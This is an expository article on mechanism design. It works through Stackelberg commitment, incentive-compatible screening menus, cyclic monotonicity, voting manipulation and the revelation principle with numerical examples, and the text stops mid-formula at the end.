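# Eliciting private types truthfully: the revelation principle and its limits when followers can misreport

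## Leaders, followers and private types

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that studies how to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested players, acting on information only they have, bring about an outcome the designer wants. The designer often has to get that information from the players. If the outcome depends on what they say, they have a reason to say whatever serves them best, so the rules must account for this. Myerson (2007), in his Nobel lecture *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, credits the economist Leonid Hurwicz with raising the basic question in 1972 of what incentive people have to share what they know.

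In many settings, one party, the leader, fixes a rule first, and the other, the follower, responds to it using private knowledge. A seller sets a price without knowing what the item is worth to the buyer. A patrol divides its time between two conservation areas without knowing how much a poacher would gain in each. An employer offers a contract without knowing how hard the worker finds the job.

### Committing first

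Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published his work on market leadership in 1934. In the standard example, two firms compete on quantity, and one fixes its output before the other moves. The leader must be unable to go back on her commitment, and the follower must see it before he acts.

Vincent Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) uses a small game to show the value of commitment. The leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. In each cell, the first number is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

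| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader plays Up and the follower plays Left, each gets 1. If she plays Up and he plays Right, she gets 3 and he gets 0. If she plays Down and he plays Left, both get 0. If she plays Down and he plays Right, she gets 2 and he gets 1.

If they move at the same time, Up is better for the leader than Down whatever the follower plays (1 instead of 0, or 3 instead of 2). The follower can work this out, so he plays Left and each gets 1. If the leader instead commits to Down before the follower moves, he prefers Right, which gives him 1 instead of 0, and she gets 2. Announcing Down without committing to it would not have the same effect, because she would gain 1 by switching back to Up at the last moment, and he would expect her to do it.

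She can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over her actions. Suppose she plays Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. The follower's expected utility, meaning his payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is 0.49 from Left and 0.51 from Right, so he plays Right. Her expected utility is then 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. This works only because he sees the probabilities but not the action drawn. If she showed him the drawn action before he chose, he would play Left whenever it was Up, and she could average at most 2, which she gets by always playing Down.

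Let x be the leader's mixed strategy, where xᵢ is the probability that she plays action i. If the follower plays action j, the leader's expected utility is U(x, j) = Σᵢ xᵢ U(i, j), and the follower's is V(x, j) = Σᵢ xᵢ V(i, j). A best response to x is any action j that maximizes V(x, j).

### Breaking ties

As the leader moves probability from Down to Up, her payoff rises from 2.49 towards 2.5. When she plays each with probability 0.5, the follower is indifferent, since Left and Right are each worth 0.5 to him. She then gets 2.5 if he plays Right but only 0.5 if he plays Left.

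The usual convention settles such ties in the leader's favour. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is a leader strategy x and a follower action j that give the leader the highest U(x, j) among all pairs in which j is a best response to x. The leader can find one by computing, for each follower action, the highest payoff she can get while keeping that action a best response, and then choosing the highest of these payoffs. In Conitzer's game, Left is a best response when Down has a probability of at most one half, and the leader can then get at most 1. Right is a best response when Down has a probability of at least one half, and she can then get at most 2.5. In equilibrium, the leader therefore plays the half-and-half mixture and the follower plays Right. The computation for each follower action is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even when the game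 is large.

There are two reasons to assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, even though he has his own interests. First, the assumption guarantees that an optimal commitment exists, as Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*. If he broke ties against her, she would want to get as close as possible to half and half without reaching it, and no strategy would be best, because 0.499 beats 0.49, 0.4999 beats 0.499, and so on. Second, she can do almost as well without the favour. If she plays Up with probability 0.499 and Down with probability 0.501, Right is strictly better for him, and her payoff falls by only 0.001.

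Von Stengel and Zamir showed that in almost all games, a leader who expects ties to go against her can still get as close as she likes to the strong Stackelberg payoff. But the optimal strategy itself can be fragile. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a unique optimal commitment, and the follower has another reply that is equally good for him but worse for her exactly when that commitment is mixed. Conitzer's game is typical in this respect.

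A leader who uses a mixture should therefore choose probabilities some distance from the tie, and how far depends on how carefully the follower optimises. With probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501, a follower who plays Left by mistake loses 0.002, while the leader loses 2.

In some games, no small adjustment to the leader's strategy will make the follower strictly prefer the response she wants. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) studies defenders whose resources must follow fixed schedules, such as air marshals assigned to sequences of flights. Because one schedule covers several targets, the defender cannot always lower the protection of one target without affecting the others. In the paper's example with four targets, the defender gets −1/3 in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses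 the second target. No nearby strategy makes him strictly prefer that target, and small adjustments can secure her at best close to −2/3. A quite different strategy would secure her almost −1/2. So in games with such constraints, relying on the tie-breaking rule can lead the leader both to overestimate her payoff and to choose the wrong strategy.

### When the leader does not know the follower

So far we have assumed that the leader knows the follower's payoffs, but in most applications she does not. The follower's *type* is his private information, usually his full set of payoffs. The standard model assumes that the leader knows the possible types and the probability of each. This distribution is called the *prior*.

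A prior can come from experience with a population of followers. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, suggest that a wildlife agency could survey past black-market prices to estimate how often each type of poacher appears. But Bollini and colleagues object that in security work the model assumes the defender knows the target preferences of every possible attacker, which they consider unreasonable in practice.

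The simplest thing a leader can do with a prior is to ask nothing and choose one strategy for everybody. Each type then makes his own best response to it. Write μ(θ) for the probability of type θ, and j(x; θ) for that type's best response to x, with ties again going the leader's way. A Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium is a strategy x that maximises

Σ_θ μ(θ) U(x, j(x; θ)),

together with the responses it brings about. It is the natural benchmark for any scheme that involves asking. It is also much harder to compute than the equilibrium against a known type, because a single strategy has to suit many possible combinations of responses at once.

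A pricing problem from Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, makes the benchmark concrete. A buyer values an item at 8, 35 or 96, each with probability one third, and the seller can charge any of these amounts. A price of 8 always sells and earns 8. A price of 35 sells two times in three and earns 23⅓ on average. A price of 96 sells one time in three and earns 32, so 96 is the seller's best single price. (A buyer who values the item at exactly 96 is indifferent. If the seller could charge a penny less, that would settle the matter.)

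### Asking, and being lied to

If the seller knew the buyer's value, she would charge exactly that and earn (8 + 35 + 96)/3 = 46⅓ on average. A leader would therefore want to ask for the follower's type, because a strategy fitted to the type does better than one strategy for all types. But if the seller asks the buyer for his value and charges whatever he names, every buyer says 8 and she earns 8, far less than she would earn without asking.

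A rule can look much fairer than this and still reward lying. Myerson describes a mediator who helps a seller and a buyer agree on a price. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with even odds in both cases, and each person knows only his or her own value. The mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a price halfway between the two. If a seller who values the object at $0 faces an honest buyer and is honest too, he sells for $10 half the time and $50 the other half, for an expected profit of $30. If he instead claims a value of $80, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but sells to the $100 buyer for $90. He lies because this raises his expected profit to $45.

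The mediator's plan is an example of a *mechanism*, a binding rule that maps messages to outcomes. In an English auction, the messages are rising bids, and the outcome is who wins and what the winner pays. In a *direct mechanism*, the only message a participant can send is a *report* of his type, which may be false. Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) treat mechanism design as a Stackelberg game in which one leader announces the rules and several followers then play by them.

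With a single follower the leader's direct mechanism takes the form of a *policy*. Gan and colleagues describe it as a menu. For each type that the follower might report, it lists a mixed strategy for the leader and a response for the follower, and the response must be a best one for the type reported. Such a pair of strategy and response is an *outcome*. The game then runs as follows:

1. The leader commits to a policy, which the follower sees.
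2. Chance draws the follower's type from the prior, and only the follower learns it.
3. The follower reports a type.
4. The leader plays the strategy that her policy lists for that report.
5. The follower responds with an action.

An important assumption in the last step is whether a follower who has made a false report can do what is best for him or must go on acting like the type he reported. Gan and colleagues assume that he must keep acting like that type, whereas Albert and colleagues let him respond as he likes.

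A second game from Albert and colleagues shows how much can depend on this. The leader and the follower each pick action 0 or action 1, and the leader earns 1 if their actions match and nothing otherwise. The follower is equally likely to be type 0, who always prefers to play action 0, or type 1, who always prefers to play action 1. Both types would like the leader to pick a different action from theirs. A follower who plays his preferred action earns 1 if the leader picks a different one and 0.5 if she matches it. His other action earns him nothing.

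If the leader knew the follower's type, she would match it and earn 1. If she uses one strategy for both types, she earns 1/2, however she mixes. Suppose instead that she asks the follower his type and plays the action that matches his report. If he can respond freely, type 0 claims to be type 1, she plays action 1, he plays action 0, and she earns nothing. Type 1 lies in the same way. No menu earns her more than 1/2 in a single round, because each type wants the treatment she would like to give the other. But if the follower must act as the type he reported, type 0 would have to play action 1 after claiming to be type 1, which earns him nothing, while the truth earns him 0.5. Both types then report honestly, and the leader earns 1.

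So asking followers for their types does not always help, but a leader who accounts for lies when she designs her policy need not lose by asking. Gan and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. For every report, the policy assigns the leader's strategy from the Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, together with the reported type's best response to it. An honest follower is then already making his best response, and he cannot gain by lying because the leader's strategy is the same whatever he reports. The leader earns what she would have earned without asking, so the best policy that keeps followers honest earns at least as much. It can earn strictly more, as in their game between a patrol and a poacher.

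Albert and colleagues point out that the leader often cannot communicate with the follower in security settings, and they use the best truthful menu mainly as a benchmark for other strategies. Gan and colleagues keep the reporting step but allow it to be indirect, so the leader may infer the follower's type from how he responds to various strategies. A poacher who wants to misreport his type then has to behave like the type of poacher he is pretending to be.

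## The constraints that truthful reporting imposes

A follower reports his type honestly when no false report would make him better off. Suppose the leader has committed to a rule f, which gives the outcome f(θ) to anyone who reports type θ. Let V(f(θ′); θ) be what a follower of true type θ gets by reporting θ′. The rule is *incentive compatible* (IC) if

V(f(θ); θ) ≥ V(f(θ′); θ)

for every type θ and every false report θ′. There is one inequality for each ordered pair of types, because a rich buyer's temptation to pose as a poor one is a different matter from a poor buyer's temptation to pose as rich. Two types give two inequalities and ten types give ninety. An indifferent follower counts as honest, which is the same convention about ties as in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

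If the follower can refuse to take part, the rule must also satisfy a participation constraint, which economists call individual rationality: V(f(θ); θ) ≥ 0 for every type, where 0 is his payoff from refusing. A seller faces this constraint because a buyer can always keep his money, but a tax authority usually does not.

Two requirements go back to Hurwicz: honesty must always be each person's best choice, and nobody may lose by taking part. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes his 1972 result that no mechanism meeting both requirements can produce fully efficient outcomes in a standard exchange economy.

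### A seller with two types of buyer

Suppose a seller can make an item of any quality q at a cost of q²/2. A buyer values the item at either 3q (the low type) or 4q (the high type), with equal probability, and only he knows which. Economists call the seller's problem *screening*. *Screening Under Competition* (2026) credits the standard framework to Mussa and Rosen (1978) and Maskin and Riley (1984).

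If the seller knew the buyer's type, she would raise quality until one more unit cost her as much as it was worth to him, and charge him its full value. The marginal cost of quality is q, so the low type would get quality 3 for a price of 9, and the high type quality 4 for 16. Her profit would be 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 on the low type and 16 − 8 = 8 on the high type, or 6.25 on average.

Suppose she offers the same two contracts without knowing the buyer's type. The high type gains nothing from the contract meant for him, since its price equals its value to him. The low contract is worth 4 × 3 = 12 to him and costs 9, so he takes it and gains 3. Every buyer then chooses quality 3, and she earns 4.5. She could get the high type to choose quality 4 by cutting its price to 13, which would also give him a gain of 3. She would then earn 4.75 on average, but she can do better by changing the low contract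 as well.

Let the low contract be quality q₁ at price p₁, and the high contract quality q₂ at price p₂. The menu has to satisfy four constraints:

- The low type takes part: 3q₁ − p₁ ≥ 0.
- The high type takes part: 4q₂ − p₂ ≥ 0.
- The low type does not pose as high: 3q₁ − p₁ ≥ 3q₂ − p₂.
- The high type does not pose as low: 4q₂ − p₂ ≥ 4q₁ − p₁.

Only two of the constraints determine the prices, as Ray (2012) shows in *Microeconomics 2* for the general two-type problem. The low type's participation constraint *binds*, meaning it holds with equality. If he had anything left over, she could raise both prices by the same amount without changing anyone's choice. So p₁ = 3q₁. The constraint that stops the high type from posing as low also binds, because if he strictly preferred his own contract, she could charge more for it. He would keep 4q₁ − 3q₁ = q₁ if he took the low contract. His own contract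 must therefore leave him q₁ too, so p₂ = 4q₂ − q₁. He is willing to take part at that price, and the low type gains nothing by posing as high as long as q₂ is at least q₁.

With these prices, the seller's average profit is

½(3q₁ − q₁²/2) + ½(4q₂ − q₁ − q₂²/2).

The seller's expected profit is highest at q₁ = 2 and q₂ = 4, so the prices are 6 and 14. She earns 6 − 2 = 4 from the low type and 14 − 8 = 6 from the high type, or 5 on average. A low type who bought the high contract would pay 14 for something worth 12 to him.

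| | Low type buys | High type buys | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types known | quality 3 for 9 | quality 4 for 16 | 6.25 |
| Same contracts, types unknown | quality 3 for 9 | quality 3 for 9 | 4.5 |
| Same qualities, high price cut | quality 3 for 9 | quality 4 for 13 | 4.75 |
| Best IC menu | quality 2 for 6 | quality 4 for 14 | 5 |

If the seller offers every buyer the same contract, her best choice is quality 3 at a price of 9, which earns her 4.5. She earns 0.5 more by asking the buyer for his type, but 1.25 less than if she already knew it, because he can lie.

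The high type keeps 16 − 14 = 2. This is his *information rent*, the amount she must leave him because he could pass for a low type. It equals the low quality times the difference between the two valuations, so each unit of quality in the low contract reduces her revenue from the high type by one unit.

She therefore makes the low contract worse than she would if she knew the type. Cutting its quality from 3 to 2.9 lets her charge a high type 0.1 more and loses her only 0.005 on a low type, because near the efficient level the last bit of quality is worth barely more than it costs to make. Cutting it from 2 to 1.9 would also let her charge a high type 0.1 more, but would lose her 0.105 on a low type, so she stops at 2. She has no reason to lower the quality of the high contract, since no other type is tempted by it.

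The larger the share of high types, the more the seller lowers the quality in the low contract. If a share α of buyers are high types, *Screening and Optimal Mechanism Design* (Hou, 2026) gives the low quality as 3 − α/(1 − α). This is 2 when α is one half and falls to zero when α reaches three quarters. At or above that share, she serves only high types and charges them the full 16.

The best menu leaves the high type indifferent between the two contracts. A price slightly below 14 would make the high type strictly prefer the contract meant for it, at almost no cost. If prices or qualities come only in fixed steps, a strict preference costs more. *Screening with Discrete Types and Discrete Contracts* (2025) analyzes the case where every constraint must hold strictly, and even the type with the worst costs must receive a small rent.

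### Which allocations payments can make truthful

An *allocation* is what each type receives apart from money, such as the two qualities above. Some allocations are beyond the reach of any payments. To see this, take two types θ > θ′, where each type's valuation is what one unit of quality is worth to him. The higher type is meant to get quality q at price p, and the lower type quality q′ at price p′. The higher type is honest only if the difference in quality is worth at least the difference in price to him, and the lower type only if it is worth no more than that to him:

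θ(q − q′) ≥ p − p′

p − p′ ≥ θ′(q − q′)

Adding these two IC inequalities cancels the payments and leaves (θ − θ′)(q − q′) ≥ 0, so the higher type must get at least as much quality as the lower one. This property is called *monotonicity*.

Payments would not have helped the leader in the previous section's matching game either. When the follower can respond freely, each type values his own treatment at 0.5 and the other type's at 1. Type 0 reports truthfully only if reporting type 1 costs at least 0.5 more than reporting type 0, and type 1 reports truthfully only if it costs at least 0.5 less, so no payments satisfy both conditions.

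Monotonicity is also sufficient under *single crossing*, which means the types can be ranked so that a higher type always values an extra unit of quality more. *The converse envelope theorem* (Sinander, 2019) extends the result from quality and money to much more general outcomes and preferences.

Single crossing also shortens the list of constraints. *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (2026) uses the standard result that, with any number of types, the seller only needs to stop each type from posing as the one just below and persuade the lowest type to take part. All of these constraints bind at the optimum, so a seller facing ten types can replace ninety IC inequalities and ten participation constraints with ten equations and the monotonicity condition.

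This pattern depends on all buyers wanting more of the same thing. In *Screening with Product Mismatch*, Tan (2026) studies buyers whose ideal products differ and finds that participation constraints help determine the allocation. When willingness to pay is correlated with the ideal product, the seller may sell the basic version to buyers who should get an advanced one, while turning away buyers whom the basic version suits better.

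Often there is no natural ranking of types at all. One buyer may care more about a car's speed and another about its size. Jean-Charles Rochet found the condition for such cases in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). A small example shows why comparing types in pairs is not enough. Types A, B and C are meant to receive outcomes a, b and c, and value them as follows:

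| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **C** | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Every pair passes the test: A and B together get 4 from their own outcomes and would get 3 if they swapped, and the same is true of the other two pairs. Yet no prices make all three report truthfully. A will take b unless b costs at least 1 more than a, B will take c unless c costs at least 1 more than b, and C will take a unless a costs at least 1 more than c. Together, these conditions would require a to cost at least 3 more than itself, which is impossible.

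Rochet's condition, *cyclic monotonicity*, rules out such loops. Let vᵢ(y) be type i's value for outcome y, and let yᵢ be the outcome meant for him. Then for every list of types 1, 2, …, k,

v₂(y₁) + v₃(y₂) + … + v₁(yₖ) ≤ v₁(y₁) + v₂(y₂) + … + vₖ(yₖ).

Under this condition, total value must never rise when each type in a cycle is given the next type's outcome instead of its own. In the example, it rises from 6 to 9, which violates the condition. Any truthful rule with payments must satisfy the condition, because the payments cancel when we add the IC inequalities around the cycle, as they did for two types. The other half of the theorem, that suitable payments exist whenever the condition holds, is harder to prove.

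*Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (Rochet, 2024) gives a way to find those payments. It adds a fictitious type who buys nothing and gets nothing. The length of a step from type i to type j is how much more j values i's outcome than i does. The smallest rent that keeps a type honest is the length of the longest path from the fictitious type to that type. In the seller's best menu, the step from the fictitious type to the low type has length 0, and the step from the low type to the high type has length (4 − 3) × 2 = 2, which is the high type's rent. If cyclic monotonicity failed, a path could grow without limit by repeating a loop, and no finite rent would be enough.

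Even without a ranking, checking pairs is enough when there are finitely many outcomes, values are linear in the type, and any blend of two possible types is also a possible type. Saks and Yu proved this in 2005, as *Convex Choice* (2024) recounts. Their theorem does not apply to the example above, which has only three isolated types.

Without a ranking, the seller also cannot know which lies she has to worry about until she chooses an allocation. The best menu can then include unusual options. For a single good with no production cost, posting a price is optimal. For two goods, Rochet reports cases in which the best menu includes an option that gives the buyer one good for certain and a chance of getting the other.

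### How the allocation determines the payments

The seller's choice of qualities limits the prices she can charge. With qualities of 2 and 4, the two IC constraints require the high type's rent to exceed the low type's by at least 2 and at most 4. If the low contract costs 6, both types report truthfully at any price from 12 to 14 for the high contract, so she picks the highest, 14.

As types get closer together, this range shrinks. If they form a continuum, it closes up altogether. A type just above θ could pose as θ and gain q(θ) for each unit by which his valuation is higher, while θ could pose as his neighbour and would lose almost exactly the same amount. The rent r(θ) must therefore rise at the rate q(θ), which gives the *envelope formula*:

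r(θ) = r(θ₀) + ∫ q(s) ds, integrating from the lowest type θ₀ up to θ.

The price is the buyer's value minus the buyer's rent, p(θ) = θq(θ) − r(θ). So the allocation determines every price up to one constant, the rent of the lowest type, which a profit-seeking seller sets to zero. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the envelope formula does not require the set of choices to have any particular structure, so it applies to a menu made up of any collection of contracts.

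Hou considers a case where valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and quality again costs q²/2. If the seller knew the buyer's type, she would provide quality θ. When she doesn't know it, raising type θ's quality slightly also raises the rent of every higher type, and those types make up a share 1 − θ of buyers. She therefore does best to provide θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1 to types above one half and nothing to types below it. The top type still gets the efficient quality of 1. The envelope formula gives him a rent of 0.25, so he pays 0.75.

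### Several agents

When several agents report at once, what a lie is worth to one of them can depend on what the others say. Write θᵢ for agent i's type and θ₋ᵢ for the types of all the others. A rule is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* if honesty is best whatever the others report:

Vᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ); θᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ); θᵢ) for every θᵢ, θ′ᵢ and θ₋ᵢ.

It is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if honesty is best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' types and provided that they are honest too:

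E[Vᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ); θᵢ)] ≥ E[Vᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ); θᵢ)] for every θᵢ and θ′ᵢ,

where the expectation is over θ₋ᵢ. Any rule that meets the dominant-strategy condition also meets the Bayesian one. With a single follower there is nobody else to have beliefs about, so the two conditions coincide.

An example from *Incentive Compatibility and Revelation Theorem* (Narahari, 2012) shows how they differ. Two contractors compete for a job. Each knows his own cost and believes that the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer asks both for their costs and hires the one who reports the lower cost.

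Suppose first that she pays the winner the amount his rival reported. A contractor's report then affects whether he gets the job but not what he is paid. If he reports his true cost, he gets the job exactly when the pay is at least that cost, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

Suppose instead that she pays the winner (1 + r)/2, where r is his own report. A contractor with a cost of 0.2 who reports truthfully wins with probability 0.8 and makes 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 if he wins, so his expected profit is 0.32. If he reports 0.79, he makes 0.695 if he wins, but he wins with probability only 0.21, so his expected profit falls to about 0.15. In general, a contractor with cost θ who reports r has an expected profit of ((1 + r)/2 − θ)(1 − r), which is highest at r = θ, so the rule is Bayesian incentive compatible. It is not dominant-strategy incentive compatible, because a contractor with a cost of 0.2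 who knew that his rival had reported 0.8 would report 0.79. Truthful reporting also depends on the prior. If the same contractor believed that his rival's cost was never below 0.5, he would report 0.5, win for certain and make 0.55.

Although the two rules give different incentives, they cost the buyer the same on average. The buyer hires the same contractor under both, and a rival whose cost is above 0.2 has an average cost of 0.6, which is what the buyer pays under the second rule. *A Short Introduction to Mechanism Design* (Pommey, 2024) derives this *revenue equivalence* from the envelope formula. If two truthful rules have the same allocation and leave the worst-off type with the same utility, each agent's expected payment is the same under both.

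Dominant-strategy rules are safer because they work whatever the agents believe about one another, but requiring them can be too strict. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates this with public projects. Under the Clarke-Groves rule, people report what a bridge is worth to them, and the authority builds it if the total exceeds the cost. Each person then pays the cost minus the sum of everyone else's reports. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy, but the payments rarely equal the cost. If the bridge costs 100 and three people value it at 50, 40 and 30, they pay 30, 20 and 10, which leaves 40 unfunded. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet balanced the budget in 1979 by requiring only Bayesian incentive compatibility. However, some people would rather not take part in their rule once they know their own type, so it works only where participation is compulsory.

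### When no payments are possible

A patrol cannot charge a poacher for the schedule he prefers. Without payments, an IC rule for one follower gives each type his favourite item from a menu, and the leader chooses only what goes on the menu. If the seller in the screening example could not charge for quality, both types would take the highest quality on offer, and she could not tell them apart. Prices let her separate them because one type wanted quality more than the other. Without prices, honest reports can separate two types only if the types rank the outcomes differently or at least one of them is indifferent.

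Even partial limits on payments cause some harm. *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (2025) considers a regulator who would like to reward a firm for admitting that its costs are low but is not allowed to subsidise it. The ban distorts the quantity produced beyond the distortion that information rents cause, and in some markets the regulator does best not to intervene.

Quotas can sometimes replace payments. If a follower reports many times and must report each type as often as it occurs, he can lie only by shuffling his reports. Cyclic monotonicity is the condition that he cannot gain by shuffling. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) cites a 2010 proof by Rahman that such quotas can make exactly the same allocations truthful as payments can.

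Voting is the extreme case because there are many agents, no money changes hands, and the agents may rank the outcomes in any order. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, gives an example with three voters and three candidates, a, b and c. The candidate with the most first places wins, and ties are broken alphabetically. One voter puts a first, another puts b first, and the third prefers c to b and b to a. If the third voter votes honestly, all three candidates tie and a, her last choice, wins, but if she puts b first, b wins.

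Changing the voting rule does not avoid the problem entirely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from three or more alternatives, without using chance and with no restriction on the voters' preferences. Every such rule has at least one of three defects: one fixed voter always gets her favourite, some alternative can never win, or some voter can sometimes gain by lying. Replacing ballots with a more elaborate game does not help either. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the theorem from the more general result that only trivial games give every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' preferences are.

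With only two alternatives, a voting rule can avoid having a dictator and still give voters no reason to lie. Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* lists all sixteen rules for two voters and two alternatives. One of them chooses *a* unless both voters prefer *b*. Neither voter is a dictator under this rule, and neither can gain by lying, since a false report can only help the alternative she likes less.

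The theorem shows only that a profitable lie exists in some situation, which might hardly ever arise. Friedgut, Keller and colleagues addressed much of this limitation for elections with three alternatives. They showed that if a rule is far from being a dictatorship and far from having only two possible winners, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability. Choosing a full ranking instead of one winner does not help much either. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves, with the aid of a computer search, that for five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, no rule can treat all voters equally, respect unanimous preferences and leave nobody with a reason to lie.

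Choosing partly by chance, such as drawing one voter at random and giving her what she wants, avoids the problem only to a limited extent. Knowing something about the voters' preferences helps more. Suppose they are choosing a tax rate, and each voter likes a rate less the further it lies from her ideal on either side. If the ideals are 10%, 20% and 40%, and the rule picks the middle one, the voter who wants 40% gains nothing by claiming to want 90%, and a claim below 20% would move the result further from her ideal.

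The theorem also allows truthful reporting when a leader faces a single follower. He is the only voter, so giving him his favourite item from a menu is a harmless kind of dictatorship. The leader can still leave off the menu anything she does not want him to choose.

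## The revelation principle and what it assumes

The seller in the screening example earned 5 on average from her best truthful menu. The *revelation principle* implies that she cannot earn more from any other procedure, such as several rounds of haggling or a rule under which buyers lie in a way she can predict and allow for. This is because any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium is also the outcome of some direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. The proof is short but relies on several assumptions, one of which can fail when a follower imitates another type.

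### The theorem and its proof

With one follower, write g(m) for the outcome that a mechanism assigns to the message m. A message can be a bid, a completed form or a full plan for ten rounds of haggling. In equilibrium, each type θ sends a message s(θ) that is at least as good for him as any other:

V(g(s(θ)); θ) ≥ V(g(m); θ) for every message m.

The leader can turn this into a direct mechanism by playing the follower's part for him. She asks for his type, works out which message that type would have sent, and applies the old rule to that message. Her new rule is f(θ) = g(s(θ)). To see that it is truthful, take a follower of type θ:

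1. If he reports honestly, he gets g(s(θ)), which is what he got in the old mechanism.
2. If he reports θ′ instead, he gets g(s(θ′)).
3. He could have had g(s(θ′)) in the old mechanism too, by sending the message s(θ′). Since s(θ) was a best message for him, he does not prefer g(s(θ′)).

Hence V(f(θ); θ) ≥ V(f(θ′); θ) for every θ and θ′, which is the IC condition. If a lie were profitable in the new mechanism, the corresponding deviation would have been profitable in the old one, which is impossible in equilibrium. As Myerson puts it, "nobody can gain by lying to himself". The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* compares the construction to proxy bidding on eBay, where a bidder enters what he is willing to pay and the software bids for him.

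The same argument works for several agents. Let sᵢ be agent i's equilibrium strategy, and let the leader play every agent's strategy for him. The inequality she needs is

Vᵢ(g(sᵢ(θᵢ), s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)); θᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(g(sᵢ(θ′ᵢ), s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)); θᵢ).

If the old strategies were dominant, the inequality holds for every θ₋ᵢ, so reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy in the new mechanism. If they formed only a Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that each was best on average given the others' strategies, the inequality holds on average over θ₋ᵢ, so the new mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible.

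The original mechanism can be a direct one in which people lie. In one equilibrium of Myerson's split-the-difference plan, the $0 seller always claims a value of $80, the $100 buyer pays $90, and the $20 buyer gets nothing. The truthful version of this equilibrium ignores the seller's report and offers the buyer the object for $90. In a second equilibrium, the buyer lies and the seller is honest, and the truthful version has a price of $10. In a third, the $0 seller and the $100 buyer each lie with probability 0.6. To reproduce this equilibrium, the mediator must lie on their behalf with the same probability, so the truthful version involves chance even though the original plan did not.

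### A first-price auction

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays his bid. A bidder who bids his full value gains nothing by winning. Suppose there are two bidders, each of whom knows his own value and believes the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

In equilibrium, each bidder bids half his value. To check this, suppose the rival bids half of his. A bid of b, up to one half, wins whenever the rival's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b. A bidder with value v therefore has an expected payoff of 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2.

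For the direct version, the seller asks each bidder for his value, halves it and enters the result as his bid. The higher report wins, and the winner pays half his report. If the rival is honest, a bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability r and expects

r(v − r/2).

The slope of this expression in r is v − r, so it is largest at r = v. With a value of 0.8, an honest bidder wins 80% of the time and pays 0.4 when he wins, for an expected gain of 0.32. If he reported 0.6, he would pay only 0.3 but win only 60% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.3. If he reported 1, he would always win but pay 0.5, which also gives an expected gain of 0.3.

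The same bidder wins and pays the same price in both versions, so the seller's average revenue is one third either way. The contractors' payment of (1 + r)/2 in the previous section comes from the same construction. It is what a contractor with cost r would bid if the buyer hired the lower bidder and paid him his bid.

The direct version of the first-price auction is truthful only in the Bayesian sense, because the original auction has no dominant strategies. A bidder with a value of 0.8 who knew that his rival had reported 0.2 would report just over 0.2 and pay about 0.1. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other bidder's bid, bidding truthfully is already a dominant strategy, so the construction leaves the auction unchanged.

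### Where the principle came from

Gibbard proved the dominant-strategy version in 1973 while working towards his theorem about voting. Vlek describes the argument in *Allan Gibbard*. If every player in a game has a dominant strategy for each way he might rank the outcomes, we can define a voting rule that plays each voter's dominant strategy for the ranking on his ballot and returns the game's outcome. No voter can gain by lying under this rule, so any limit on truthful voting rules also applies to games of this kind.

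Researchers then extended the principle to Bayesian equilibrium. Myerson lists the independent discoveries as Holmström (1977), Rosenthal (1978), Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), his own (1979), and Harris and Townsend (1981), and says they built on ideas of Gibbard and Robert Aumann. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Myerson with the most general version, which also covers mechanisms with several stages and agents who take hidden actions.

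Soviet control theorists worked on similar problems separately. In *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, Novikov (2026) matches the revelation principle with the "fair play principle" that Vladimir Burkov formulated in 1969, and notes that the two schools did not cite each other in the early years.

### One optimisation instead of a search

Without the principle, a leader looking for the best mechanism would have to consider every possible set of messages and every rule for turning them into outcomes, and then solve the game that each one creates. With it, she can choose f to maximise

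Σ_θ μ(θ) U(f(θ); θ)

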